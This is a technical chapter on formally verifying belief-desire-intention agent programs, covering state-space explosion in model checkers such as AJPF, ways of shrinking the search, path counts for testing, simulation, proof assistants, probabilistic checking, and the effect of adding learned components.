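The check that confirmed the repair to the aircraft agent's fuel beliefs ran for almost two hours, although the agent flew only one mission in a simplified environment. Each extra input, intention or agent can multiply the number of states a checker must examine. Engineers call this growth state-space explosion. How large an agent they can verify depends on how quickly the number of states grows and how long the checker spends on each one.

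### How the number of states grows

If the nuclear rover's ten yes-or-no percepts can vary independently, the environment model allows 1,024 combinations in each reasoning cycle. There are then about a million possible input sequences over two cycles and more than a billion over three.

A checker that recognises repeated states doesn't have to follow every sequence separately. If the agent keeps only its latest percepts, all sequences that end in the same combination leave it with the same beliefs, so it can have only 1,024 different sets of beliefs however long the rover runs. Remembering earlier percepts raises this number. If the ten percepts are hazards and the agent also permanently records each hazard it detects, then each hazard is present and recorded, absent but recorded, or absent and never recorded, which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sets.

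Intentions add their own combinations. If an agent has m intentions with n₁, n₂, …, nₘ steps left, and the interpreter may take the next step from any of them, the number of possible orders is

(n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)! / (n₁! n₂! … nₘ!).

The numerator counts every order of all the steps. Dividing by the denominator leaves only the orders that keep each intention's own steps in sequence. Two intentions of five steps each can run in 252 orders, and three such intentions can run in 756,756.

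There are far fewer states than orders in which the steps can be executed. If the steps have no other lasting effect, a state consists only of the number of steps completed in each intention. A five-step intention has six possible positions, from no steps done to all five, so two intentions have 6² = 36 states and three have 6³ = 216. An agent that has executed one step of each intention is in the same state whichever step came first. But if the agent kept a log of its steps in order, the two intentions would produce 923 states instead of 36.

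Gwendolen runs the newest intention first by default, which reduces the number of orders in which steps can run but not necessarily the number of states. Suppose a new five-step intention arrives while an older five-step one is under way. The new one can start after zero to five of the older one's steps and then runs to the end, so there are six possible orders. Together, those orders still pass through all 36 combinations of positions in the two intentions.

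Multiplying the separate factors gives an upper limit on the size of the search. An agent with p yes-or-no percepts, b other yes-or-no beliefs and the intentions above has at most

2^(p+b) × (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) × … × (nₘ + 1)

states. With ten percepts, five other beliefs and two five-step intentions, the limit is about 1.2 million. Two such agents together could have up to 1.4 trillion. The program usually rules out most of these combinations, so the limit says what could happen and not what a checker will find.

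The property can also multiply the states, because the checker pairs each state of the program with a position in the automaton for the property. That automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. For this reason, in one check Dennis and colleagues let only one of the satellite's thrusters break. The formula for that check had four assumptions, and covering all three thrusters would have needed eight.

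### What one state costs

Webster and colleagues published AJPF's own statistics for the successful fuel check. The run found 365 new states in 1 hour 58 minutes 46 seconds, or about 19.5 seconds per state. At that rate, searching 16,609 states, the size of the largest satellite check, would take almost four days.

The search also returned 261 times to states it had already explored. Reaching a known state requires executing the program just as reaching a new one does, so it is fairer to divide the time by all 626 arrivals, giving about 11.4 seconds each. The earlier check, which found the fuel fault, reached 28 new states and one old one in 5 minutes 41 seconds, or about 11.8 seconds per arrival. That check finished sooner because, as *Model Checking AORTA* explains, AJPF combines the program with the automaton progressively during the search, so it can stop at the first violation without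 building the rest.

AJPF typically records a state only where the program can branch, so each arrival at a state involves a lot of work. The whole run executed about 1.7 billion Java instructions. An ordinary Java virtual machine would probably execute that many in seconds, so most of the two hours seems to have been overhead from running the program inside JPF. The run never used more than 70 megabytes, so memory was not the constraint.

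The 365 states also represent many more possible flights. The deepest path in the search had 37 levels. If every level had offered two options and JPF had detected no repeated states, there could have been 2³⁷ paths, or about 137 billion.

The satellite checks took much less time per state, between about 0.15 and 1.2 seconds. Total time did not depend only on the number of states. One check of the lead satellite's agent covered 1,381 states in 18 minutes, while another covered 1,563 in 11 minutes. Dennis and colleagues explain that new states take longer to generate when the agent has to do a lot of logical inference from its rules.

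### Published cases

The table compares checks for which researchers have published a time. A dash marks a number that doesn't appear with the results.

| Case | Year | Plans | Agents | Inputs that can vary | States | Time | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite without faults | 2018 | – | 1 | 2 percepts | 33 | 10 s | AJPF |
| Satellite, one thruster can break | 2018 | – | 1 | 4 percepts | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s | AJPF |
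| Satellite, three thrusters can break | 2018 | – | 1 | 8 percepts | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s | AJPF |
| Satellite leader, changing formation | 2018 | – | 1 | 4 messages | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s | AJPF |
| First Gwendolen aircraft agent | 2011 | 44 | 1 | Sensor, navigation and clearance alerts | – | Minutes to hours | AJPF |
| VEC123 aircraft agent | 2014 | – | 1 | Replies from seven subsystems | 365 | 1 h 58 min 46 s | AJPF |
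| Follower in a vehicle platoon | 2016 | – | 1 | Percepts and messages in any combination | – | About 12 h | AJPF |
| Warehouse robots, one delivery each | 2024 | – | 4 | Success or failure of actions | 1,799 | 1 min 32 s | vGOAL translator and NuSMV |
| Warehouse robots, three deliveries each | 2024 | – | 4 | Success or failure of actions | 45,743 | 7 h 21 min | vGOAL translator and NuSMV |

The state counts use different units, so they cannot be used to rank the tools. The satellite figures are for pairs of a program state and an automaton position, the aircraft figure is for snapshots of the running Java program, and the warehouse figures are for combinations of the agents' beliefs and current goals. The tests were also run on different computers.

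The three checks of the single satellite give some idea of how inputs affect the search. Two percepts allow 4 combinations, four allow 16 and eight allow 256. The number of states grew about 88-fold from two percepts to four, and less than sixfold from four to eight. The number of percepts does not fully explain this pattern, because the four-percept check used the formula with four assumptions and therefore a larger automaton.

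The number of plans is a poor guide to how hard an agent is to check. Webster and colleagues point out that a deterministic program executes the same way every time and so never branches. An agent with a thousand plans would have only one execution if its inputs never varied. Twenty independent percepts, however, might make an agent with only a few plans impossible to search. Published plan counts for agents checked with AJPF are small, ranging from one in the 2025 safety monitor for a nuclear robot to 44 in the aircraft agent.

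### Making the search smaller

Simplifying an agent's percepts can reduce the number of states to check. Webster and colleagues describe a sensor that detects an aircraft 541.2 feet away, on a heading of 220.8° and at 161.3 knots. The agent could store these numbers exactly, round them to 540, 220 and 160, or store only whether the separation is safe. If distances go up to 20,000 feet and speeds up to 300 knots, there are about 2 trillion combinations of values to one decimal place, about 2 million when values are rounded to the nearest ten, and two for the yes-or-no belief. A proof that uses the yes-or-no belief still applies to the real agent, provided that the agent receives only that belief and the environment model allows every value and every change that could occur.

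Leaving percepts out is more drastic. The satellite agent could in principle receive reports about eight positions, three broken thrusters and paths to eight positions. If these 19 facts all varied independently, there would be 524,288 combinations, not counting the reports about fuel lines. The ten-second check allowed only two of the facts to vary, so its result does not cover a satellite that receives reports of any of the others.

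VEC123's agent polls its seven subsystems one at a time. If they all reported together, each with one yes-or-no fact, the agent would face 2⁷ = 128 combinations. When it polls them in turn, it faces two possibilities at each poll. This helps only if the agent handles and deletes each answer before requesting the next. If it stored all seven answers, the same 128 combinations would build up over a round of polling. The forgotten fuel belief was therefore a problem for the checker as well as for the aircraft, since it could make otherwise identical states distinct.

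Webster and colleagues give no figure for the saving. The proof remains valid because the agent polls in the same way when it flies. However, the agent reacts more slowly because it learns of an intruder only when it next polls the sensor.

Most of VEC123's printed plans begin with a lock and end with an unlock, which makes the steps between them atomic. If two five-step intentions each ran as a single locked step, the number of orders would fall from 252 to 2 and the combined positions from 36 to 4. For three intentions, the orders would fall from 756,756 to 6 and the positions from 216 to 8. These figures are calculated, and Webster and colleagues did not measure the effect on VEC123. If an engineer adds locks so that the check can finish, the proof covers the deployed agent only if the locks stay in its program.

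A checker can sometimes get a similar gain without changing the program. With *partial-order reduction*, it explores only one order of two steps when neither affects the other or the property. If no step in either intention affected the other intention or the property, the checker could follow one order through 11 states instead of exploring all 36.

Property-based slicing deletes the parts of a program that cannot affect the property being checked. *State-Space Reduction Techniques in Agent Verification* (Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, 2004) introduced an algorithm that does this for AgentSpeak programs. Suppose the delivery drone also had plans for telling customers where their parcels are. If these plans changed nothing that the flight plans use, an engineer checking a property about the battery could delete them, along with the percept for a customer's question. Removing one yes-or-no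 percept halves the number of input combinations.

Bordini and colleagues tried the slicing algorithm on code for a scenario based on Mars rovers' routine tasks. They reported a "significant reduction in the state space" in their initial results. This is encouraging, but without a figure it is hard to compare with other methods. The work led to a journal paper, *Property-based slicing for agent verification* (2009). Slicing for AJPF was still in progress when Dennis and colleagues described their satellite checks.

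Slicing preserves the proof only if the deleted parts also have no influence through the interpreter. In the five-plan drone example, handling a customer's request used up the cycle in which the drone could have chosen a plan for returning, so it flew another leg of its delivery. If an engineer had deleted the request and the plan for handling it because neither mentions flying, the checker would have missed this mistake.

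*Practical Model Reductions for Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) describes a related tool that removes chosen variables from a model. The tool works on the separate descriptions of the agents and never generates their combined state space, which might be too large to generate. For an "always" property, removing a variable is safe if every choice that depended on it can go either way in the reduced model, because this makes the reduced model an over-approximation. The tool takes general models of agents, so someone with a BDI program would first have to translate the program into such a model and justify the translation.

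In the satellite work, checking the leader and its followers separately probably reduced the search the most. The largest search for a leader forming a line had 1,563 states, and the search for a follower had 472. A leader and four followers could together have up to 1,563 × 472⁴ states, or about 78 trillion, whereas checking all five separately would involve 3,451 states. Dennis and colleagues then combine the results by deduction, so the conclusion holds only if their assumptions about the messages and the other agents are correct.

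### Generating and checking states faster

Exporting AJPF's graph to SPIN or PRISM avoids generating the program states again for every property, but it does not reduce their number. If each of VEC123's 23 properties took as long to check as the fuel property, running AJPF 23 times would take more than 45 hours. With the two-stage method, AJPF would generate the graph only once, although that could take longer than one ordinary check.

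The published evidence for the gain is limited. Yang and Holvoet cite a property from the paper on AJPF, *Model checking agent programming languages*, that took 65 seconds to verify in SPIN and 9 hours in AJPF. SPIN was about 500 times faster, but this is only one property, and an engineer using the two-stage method would still have to wait for AJPF to generate the graph. According to Yang and Holvoet, PRISM was much more efficient than both AJPF and SPIN in the experiments in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, but the largest example had only 408 states. These results give little idea of how the method would perform on an agent with a million states.

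Another way to avoid executing the agent is to translate its program directly. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) describes a translator that creates a PRISM variable for every belief and another for every plan, to record the plan's progress. PRISM then reproduces each reasoning cycle in two steps, first updating the beliefs and then the progress through the plans. The translation takes only tens of milliseconds on a laptop.

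That time does not include PRISM's search. Twenty yes-or-no beliefs still allow about a million combinations, before counting the plans. The result also concerns the translated model, so, as with AgentSpeak(F), someone has to show that the translation behaves like the agent.

### Many goals in vGOAL

Yang and Holvoet's warehouse results show how much an apparently small change in the task can enlarge the search. When each of the three robots had one delivery to make from the same station, the model had 1,799 states. When each had three deliveries to make from a mixture of two stations, it had 45,743. The number of states grew by a factor of about 25, but the total time grew by a factor of almost 290, from a minute and a half to more than seven hours.

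Generating the model took about 94% of the time in the larger case, and NuSMV's search took the rest. The time needed to generate each state rose from about 0.05 to 0.55 seconds. Between the two largest scenarios, the number of states doubled and the generation time almost quadrupled. This pattern would arise if the translator compared each new state with a list of all the earlier ones, though Yang and Holvoet do not discuss the cause. If so, storing the states more efficiently could save hours without changing the proof.

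Yang and Holvoet also looked for a way to avoid the full search. A vGOAL state contains only an agent's current goal, so a long list of repeated goals can lead back to states the checker has already visited. They prove that a single agent's list can be shortened to its first goal plus one later copy of each different goal, without losing any states.

The theorem does not extend to several agents. When two robots each had two identical deliveries from one station and the third had two from the other, there were 16,139 states. A third identical delivery for each robot raised the number to 22,652.

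For several agents, Yang and Holvoet instead split the problem into smaller models. They used eleven for the largest warehouse scenario. Three each contained a single robot making its own series of deliveries. The other eight, one for each combination of the two stations, contained all three robots making one delivery each. The eleven models had 24,355 states in total, and generating and checking them took about 25 minutes instead of more than seven hours.

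This method searches quickly for errors but does not prove that there are none. None of the eleven models includes a robot starting its second delivery while another is still working. If two robots could block each other only in that situation, all eleven models would still pass.

An error in one of the small models also needs confirmation, even though, according to Yang and Holvoet's theorem, any such error shows that the full specification is unsound. Some of the models start a robot on a delivery that, in the full scenario, it would reach only later and from a different place. An error that depends on that starting point might never occur in the full scenario.

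### Which remedies keep the proof

| Remedy | Published gain | When a successful check still covers the deployed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler percepts | No direct comparison | The deployed agent uses the same simple percepts, and the model allows everything they can do |
| Leaving percepts out | No direct comparison | Only while the missing percepts never occur |
| Polling | Smaller state space, no figure | The deployed agent polls in the same way |
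| Atomic steps | No figure | The deployed program has the same locks |
| Slicing | "Significant" reduction | The deleted parts cannot affect the property, even through the interpreter |
| Separate checks of each agent | No direct comparison | The assumptions about the other agents hold |
| Export to SPIN or PRISM | About 500 times faster for one property in SPIN, before counting the time to generate a graph | The exporter and the second checker are correct |
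| Direct translation to PRISM | Translation in tens of milliseconds | The translation matches the program and its interpreter |
| Splitting vGOAL goals | 25 minutes instead of more than 7 hours | Never on its own, because the small models leave out some executions |

### Limits of the tools and limits of the problem

Some of the obstacles come from the software, and better tools could remove them. JPF's overhead made each step of the aircraft check take about 11 seconds, and running AJPF once per property repeats most of the work. Dennis and colleagues call the slowness of the technology their most urgent problem.

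Better tools would not stop the growth itself. One more yes-or-no fact that the agent has to remember can double the number of states. If SPIN's 500-fold advantage applied to the whole process, it would therefore pay for only about nine more such facts. A computer a thousand times faster would pay for ten. With several agents, the combinations can make model checking as intractable as thorough testing, as Mendez and Kampik (2025) note in *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?*

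The agent's design matters more than the checker's speed. Ten percepts that the agent handles and forgets one at a time may add only a few dozen states, while ten that it stores together can multiply the total by 1,024. An engineer can often keep the search small by dividing decisions between agents, deleting beliefs that the agent no longer needs and passing on only the distinctions that affect a decision. This works when the decisions are separate, but if the right choice depends on all ten percepts at once, the agent has to store them together and the checker has to consider their combinations.

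A search of individual states also requires a finite number of them. VEC123's fuel beliefs include the number of the message that reported the fuel level. This causes no difficulty in a single flight, which produces only three such messages. If the aircraft flew one mission after another and kept counting, every message would create a new state and the search would never end. The programmer could solve this by restarting the count after each flight. An agent whose decisions depend on an unlimited history has no such simple fix, and a faster checker would reach more of its states but never all of them.

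## Testing, theorem proving and probabilistic checking

When a model checker cannot finish, an engineer can test the agent on a sample of cases or prove the property by logical argument instead of by search. When the check finishes but the property fails only because of rare chance events, the engineer can calculate how likely the agent is to fail.

### Counting the paths through an agent

Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, calculated how many tests it would take to cover every path a BDI agent could take. A path is a sequence of actions, along with whether each one succeeded or failed.

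A goal-plan tree represents the program. Below each goal are the plans that could achieve it, and below each plan are its subgoals. If a plan fails, the agent tries the goal's other plans, once each, as PRS does.

Suppose a delivery drone has two plans for delivering a parcel, and both have the body

prepare; +!reach_customer; confirm_address; +!hand_over; report

In one plan, "prepare" means taking off at once, and in the other it means swapping the battery first. The drone can reach the customer by a direct or a sheltered route, and can hand over the parcel by winch or by landing. Each of these options is a plan with a single action, and any action can fail. The paths add up as follows:

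1. The drone can reach the customer in four ways: either route works at once, or either fails and the other works. It can fail in two ways, because both routes can fail in either order. Handing over the parcel has the same numbers.
2. A delivery plan can therefore succeed in 4 × 4 = 16 ways. It can fail while preparing (1 way), reaching the customer (2), confirming the address (4), handing over the parcel (4 × 2 = 8) or reporting (4 × 4 = 16), which makes 31.
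3. The whole delivery can succeed with the first plan the drone tries in 2 × 16 = 32 ways, and with the other plan after a failure in 2 × 31 × 16 = 992 ways. It can fail in 2 × 31 × 31 = 1,922 ways.

A tree with only 14 actions therefore has 2,946 paths. If the drone gave up at the first failure, there would be 34.

The general formula covers trees in which every goal has j plans, every plan above the bottom layer has k subgoals, and ℓ actions come before, between and after the subgoals. Let S and F be the numbers of successful and failed paths, g_d a goal at the top of d layers of goals, and p_d a plan with d layers of goals below it. Then

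S(g_d) = Σᵢ₌₁ʲ [j!/(j − i)!] × F(p_{d−1})^(i−1) × S(p_{d−1})

F(g_d) = j! × F(p_{d−1})^j

S(p_d) = S(g_d)^k

F(p_d) = ℓ + (F(g_d) + ℓS(g_d)) × (S(g_d)^k − 1)/(S(g_d) − 1),

with S(p₀) = 1 and F(p₀) = ℓ. In the first line, i is the number of plans the agent tries. The drone has j = k = 2, ℓ = 1 and d = 2.

Adding one more layer of goals gives a tree with 62 actions. It has about 25 trillion paths with failure handling and 742 without. At a thousand tests a second, covering all 25 trillion would take almost 800 years.

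Winikoff and Cranefield checked their model by programming two small trees in JACK, which produced the 6 and 162 paths they had predicted. They also applied the formulas to a business workflow with 57 goals at the car maker Daimler. Even with only one action in each plan at the bottom of the tree, the workflow had about 1.1 million paths without failure handling and 1.6 trillion with it.

The count does not apply to Gwendolen, because a Gwendolen agent can retry a failed action forever, so the number of paths has no limit.

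The same failure handling makes the agent much more reliable. Suppose each action fails 5% of the time, each goal has three plans and each plan three subgoals. With three layers of goals, the agent fails in 72% of runs if it gives up at the first failure, but in only 0.81% if it tries other plans. Both figures assume that failures are independent. That assumption would be wrong if one storm blocked both of the drone's routes.

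Reliability also makes failures hard to test. Most of the paths in such a tree end in failure, but random testing would reach them in fewer than one run in a hundred. A path can also succeed and still be wrong, as in Winikoff and Cranefield's example of a traffic controller that turns every light at a junction green. A tester therefore has to decide what the agent should do on each path, as well as check whether it achieves its goal.

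### Covering every branch instead

Testers seldom try to cover every path. A common minimum is branch coverage, in which the tests together take every option at every choice at least once. Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, calculated how many tests branch coverage would require for the same trees.

| Plans per goal, subgoals per plan, layers | Actions | Paths without failure handling | Paths with failure handling | Tests for branch coverage |
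|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3 | 62 | 742 | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 141 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 363 | 7.9 million | 3.6 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 6,391 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 776 | 7.6 trillion | 9.1 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 1,585 |
| 3, 4, 3 | 627 | 52 billion | 1.1 × 10¹⁸⁵ | 10,777 |

A team could realistically run all of these test suites. Turning off failure handling removes most of the paths but does not greatly reduce the number of tests needed for branch coverage.

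BDI programs always have more paths to test than ordinary programs of the same size, but they don't always need more tests for branch coverage. An ordinary program with 62 statements and a realistic amount of error handling needs at most 122 tests for branch coverage, compared with 141 for a BDI program of the same size. One with 776 statements can need 6,940, compared with 1,585 for the BDI program.

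Branch coverage can miss faults that depend on what the agent did earlier. Suppose the sheltered route uses so much power that a drone cannot take off again if it then lands to release its parcel. One test could combine the sheltered route with the winch, and another the direct route with landing. Together they would exercise both options at each choice and pass, but neither would test the sheltered route with landing. Winikoff therefore treats branch coverage as a minimum and notes the case for covering paths when an agent's history matters.

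### Simulating the code that will be deployed

A test also has to reproduce the timing of the real system. In *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation*, Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues (2026) ran BDI agents in a simulator whose clock jumps from one event to the next. Engineers often rewrite an agent for a simulator, so the tested program differs from the deployed one. In this study, the agents obtain the time, random numbers, percepts and messages through one interface, so the same agent code can run in the simulator or as an ordinary program. A tester can also repeat a failed run exactly by reusing its random seed.

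They compared three ways of dividing the agents' reasoning into events:

- In one event, every agent completes a reasoning cycle.
- In one event, a single agent completes a cycle.
- In one event, a single agent completes one phase of its cycle: sensing, deliberating or acting.

Only the last setting allows the world to change between an agent's observation and its action.

The test program controlled 17 simulated drones. A leader flew in a circle while 16 followers tried to stay evenly spaced around it, 2.5 metres away. Baiardi and colleagues ran each configuration 100 times. When all the agents reasoned together once a second, the followers kept the formation. When each phase of the reasoning cycle was a separate event, they lost the formation at one cycle a second and needed about two cycles a second to keep it. A developer who tested only the coarsest setting, with all the agents reasoning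 together, would have approved drones that reasoned too slowly.

Baiardi and colleagues then ran the same code on a desktop computer, with a separate thread for each drone, and the followers again failed to settle into formation. This supports the finer setting, but the drones' movements and communication were still emulated. They had deliberately written the program to depend on tight synchronisation, so the experiment shows that coarse timing can hide a known weakness, but not how often it hides faults in ordinary programs.

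Model checking can miss the same kind of fault. In the satellite checks, percepts changed only when the agent acted, so these checks also left out changes between a decision and the resulting action. An exhaustive search with coarse timing may miss a fault that a few simulated runs with finer timing would expose.

Simulation gives statistical evidence. If an agent completes n independent runs without failing, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A hundred clean runs support a limit of 3%, and a limit of one in a million would take about three million runs. The figure applies only to the simulated conditions. Simulated flights missed the VEC123 aircraft agent's fuel fault because they did not cover the conditions that cause it.

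### Proofs checked by a proof assistant

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. A person usually has to supply the definitions and much of the argument, but the proof can cover infinitely many states, which a state-by-state search cannot.

For example, an engineer could prove by induction that an aircraft agent that numbers its fuel messages forever never believes two fuel levels at once:

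1. At the start, the agent has no belief about fuel.
2. Whenever a step adds a fuel belief, the same step deletes any old one.

The property then holds after any number of messages. To establish the second point, the engineer must examine every plan and interpreter rule that could add a fuel belief. With the original VEC123 program, the proof would have got stuck at the missing deletion. But a stuck proof, unlike a counterexample, does not show whether the program is wrong or the engineer needs a better argument.

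Jensen's *Machine-Checked Verification of Cognitive Agents* (2022) applies this approach to GOAL agents, using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to formalise a logic for reasoning about an agent's beliefs and goals. The user proves what each action preserves or changes, then combines these results to prove a claim about whole executions. The work provides a foundation for such proofs, but it covers only single agents and small examples, so it does not show that they are practical for an agent with dozens of plans. There appears to be no published measure of how the human effort grows with program size.

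Mendez and Kampik translate programs written in the language Soda into Scala, to run them, and into Lean, a proof assistant, to prove properties of them. Their example, which is not a BDI agent, is a trusted mediator that transfers items and money between buyers and sellers. They proved that changing an item in a list does not change the list's length, which helps to show that a sale neither creates nor destroys an item.

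Mendez and Kampik report that even properties that sound this trivial take substantial effort to prove. For example, they needed two definitions of a list's length, a simple one for the proof and a faster one for the running program. They also had to prove that the two always agree.

The proof also depends on the two translations having the same meaning. A natural number in Lean can be as large as necessary, but the Scala version uses 32-bit integers, which wrap round to negative values when they exceed about 2.1 billion. A theorem that a deposit never reduces a balance could therefore be true in Lean but false in the running program. The Lean proofs also do not cover the external libraries that the Scala program uses, including the one the agents use to communicate.

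### From "always" to "with probability at least p"

Some properties fail for reasons that no programmer can remove. Suppose a drone with a low battery tries the direct route back to base, which fails 10% of the time. It then tries the sheltered route, which fails 20% of the time. The property

□(B battery_low → ◇B at_base)

fails because both routes may fail. If the failures are independent, this happens with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the drone returns with probability 0.98. A probabilistic model checker can compare this number with a limit. Writing P≥0.95[φ] for "φ holds with probability at least 0.95", the engineer can replace the property in two ways:

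- □(B battery_low → P≥0.95[◇B at_base]) requires at least a 95% chance of returning after each warning. The drone satisfies this.
- P≥0.95[□(B battery_low → ◇B at_base)] requires at least a 95% chance that the drone returns after every warning in its whole period of operation. If there are ten warnings, the chance is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so the drone fails.

The English phrase "returns with 95% probability" could mean either.

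The failure rates have to come from outside the checker, for example from test flights. Ten failures in 100 flights would give an estimate of 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 18%. The assumption that the two routes fail independently also needs evidence. If strong wind often blocks both routes, the sheltered route might fail half the time after the direct one has failed, and the chance of returning would then fall from 98% to 95%.

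The program may also leave a choice open. If the drone has only enough power for one attempt and may choose either route, its chance of returning is 80% or 90%, depending on the route. The checker can report both the minimum and the maximum, but a guarantee has to use the minimum.

### The Limited Instruction Set Agent

*A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, the source of the translator into PRISM described in the previous section, presents a BDI agent designed specifically for such calculations. This Limited Instruction Set Agent (LISA) handles every waiting event and advances every active plan in each reasoning cycle, so the model does not need to record which events and intentions are still waiting. However, two plans can therefore issue conflicting commands at the same moment. A designer can check for this by calculating the maximum probability that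 the agent ever turns left and right at once.

The case study is a vessel that searches an area of sea for mines. It has 10 plans, 3 rules, 4 percepts and 5 reports on the results of actions. If it has missed part of an area, it may go back immediately or at the end of the mission. With this choice left open, the model had 270,268 states, and the minimum probability of completing the mission within 100 steps was 0.636. A version without open choices had 157,072 states and a probability of 0.639. PRISM took about 38 seconds to build each model and 2 seconds to compute the probability. The model uses two steps for each reasoning cycle, so 100 steps appear to mean about 50 cycles.

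The designer writes the probabilities into the agent's program. One line gives rough seas a probability of 0.5 and an average arrival time of ten cycles. Another gives a 60% chance that human operators tell a waiting vessel to continue and a 40% chance that they abort. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* presents no measurements to support these values. The result therefore shows that the calculation is feasible, but is not a prediction about a real vessel.

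The paper also has a theorem about when a LISA program leaves no choices open. It requires every plan to have a different triggering condition, which combines an event with a guard. Taken literally, this requirement is too weak. In the five-plan delivery drone, the two plans for returning have different guards, but both apply when the wind is calm. The guards also have to exclude each other, or the model may leave out a choice that the agent has.

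Once PRISM has built the model, the agent could also query the model during a mission to find the plan most likely to succeed. A two-second answer may be fast enough for a slow vessel deciding where to search next, but too slow for a car deciding whether to brake.

### Bigraph models

LISA simplifies the agent to keep the model manageable. Archibald, Calder, Sevegnani and Xu instead model CAN, a BDI language that includes recovery from failure and goals that describe a state to reach. They use bigraphs, diagrams that show which objects are inside others and which are linked. An agent's beliefs and intentions are objects inside the agent, and each step of its reasoning rewrites part of the diagram. The tool BigraphER applies the rewriting rules to generate the possible states, and PRISM checks the result.

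Their *Quantitative Modelling and Analysis of BDI Agents* (2023) adds probabilities to the outcomes of actions, as the vGOAL translator does, and to the agent's choice of plans and intentions. In a smart-manufacturing example, the choice of which intention to advance affected the chance of success much more than the choice of plan. Even high rates of action failure sometimes made little difference, because the agent could recover. This agrees with Winikoff and Cranefield's calculation that trying other plans greatly reduces failure. But this is one example, and action failures would matter more in an agent with few alternative plans.

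### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What a successful result supports | Size reached | Human effort | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch-coverage testing | Every option at every choice has worked at least once | Calculated for trees of up to 776 actions | Writing the tests and deciding the right behaviour for each | A fault needs a combination of choices that no test includes |
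| Simulation | An estimated failure rate in the simulated conditions | 17 drones, with 100 runs per configuration | Building a realistic environment | Coarse timing or unrepresentative conditions hide a fault |
| Theorem proving | The property holds on every execution, even with infinitely many states | Small single GOAL agents, and a list operation in a trading program | Usually the highest, because a person has to guide the proof | The deployed program differs from the definitions in the proof |
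| Probabilistic checking | The probability that the model satisfies the property | 10 plans and 270,268 states | Building the model and measuring the probabilities | The probabilities are guesses, or failures are not independent |

PRISM still has to cover the whole model, so probabilistic checking does not solve state-space explosion. An engineer whose search is too large should usually start with branch-coverage tests and simulation, which need the least new theory and can find faults within days. Theorem proving is worth the effort for a small rule that safety depends on, especially if the rule involves a count with no upper limit. If the search finishes but success depends on unreliable equipment, trials can supply the failure rates for a probabilistic model.

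## Adding learned components or language models to a verified agent

The proofs in the earlier sections cover programs whose plans a programmer wrote before verification. Engineers now often want to add a neural network, an automatic planner or a language model to these programs. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) reports that researchers propose dozens of frameworks combining machine learning with BDI agents every year. Whether an existing proof still applies depends on which part of the agent the new component replaces.

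The nuclear rover is a convenient example. Suppose AJPF has confirmed two properties of its agent, with percepts and messages arriving in any combination:

- The route property is □(B unsafe(r) → ¬I take(r)). The agent never intends to take a route r that it believes is unsafe.
- The recall property is □(B recalled → ◇I return). Whenever the agent believes that its operators have recalled it, it eventually intends to return. (It deletes the belief once it is back.)

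### A learned perception system

The team could install a neural network that judges from camera images and detector readings whether a route is unsafe. Luckcuck and colleagues would confine learning to narrow jobs like this. Both properties would still hold, because AJPF has already checked them for every combination of percepts, including wrong ones. The team could retrain the network without repeating the check, as long as the network sends the agent the same kinds of percept.

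The timing of the percepts may still cause trouble. A stored map classifies a route the same way for the whole drive, but a network's classification can change from one image to the next. If percepts in the environment model changed only when the agent acted, as in the satellite checks, AJPF never examined a route that becomes unsafe while the rover is driving it. In that case, the agent could believe that the route is unsafe while still intending to take it. The team would have to repeat the check with percepts that can change in any cycle. They would also have to decide how much delay to allow, because a rover that abandoned the route one cycle after the warning would violate the formula as written.

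A new kind of percept also requires a check that the agent has plans for it. For example, if the network can report uncertainty about a route, the agent needs plans for that report.

The claim that the rover stays out of high radiation now depends on the network's accuracy. If the network misses one unsafe route in 100 and its errors are independent, it has an 87% chance of missing at least one of 200 unsafe routes. Retraining changes the error rate, so the team has to measure it again each time, although the proof about the agent remains valid.

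### Plans that change while the agent runs

Machines wear out, and a plan that worked at launch may stop working. Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, propose an extension of Gwendolen that would repair its own plans. Their agent keeps a "self-model", which lists the conditions each action needs and the results it should produce. The repair would work as follows:

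1. The agent compares what an action achieved with the results in the self-model.
2. If the action keeps failing, the agent changes its status from functional to suspect and then to deprecated.
3. A planner looks for a replacement among the actions the agent already has. If it finds nothing suitable, a learning algorithm works out a new action description.
4. The planner patches the affected plans.
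5. AJPF checks the patched program, and the agent then resumes its mission.

In their example, a Mars rover finds that its route to a rock sample is blocked and looks for another. They implemented none of this, and their published monitoring algorithm would not work as written. It declares a failure as soon as an action's results differ from the expected ones, even while the action is still running. A rover halfway to a waypoint is not yet at the waypoint, so every journey would count as a failure. Their description of the Mars example avoids this problem because the journey counts as a failure only once the rover exceeds a limit on time or energy.

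Stringer and colleagues assume that the agent must be checked again whenever its plans change. They suggest that this might sometimes be unnecessary when a replacement action achieves the same results as the old one, but leave the conditions to future work. The rover's two properties suggest what those conditions might be. If the rover drives more slowly on a damaged wheel but its program stays the same, both properties still hold, because AJPF's check already allowed for any percepts after the action. Only the assumption that the rover eventually arrives needs new evidence. If the planner writes a different route into a plan, the route property needs re-checking even though both routes end at the same waypoint, because the new plan may not test whether its route is unsafe.

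Recording past failures would also enlarge the search. An agent that records whether each of five actions is functional, suspect or deprecated has 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations of statuses in addition to its other beliefs.

Re-checking during a mission takes time. A robot could in principle start Yang and Holvoet's automated vGOAL checks without an engineer, but the longest took more than seven hours. The agent would need a verified way to wait and a safe place to do it. A rover can usually stand still, but Stringer and colleagues accept that their design may not suit drones, for which a controlled stop could be safer than an attempt to recover.

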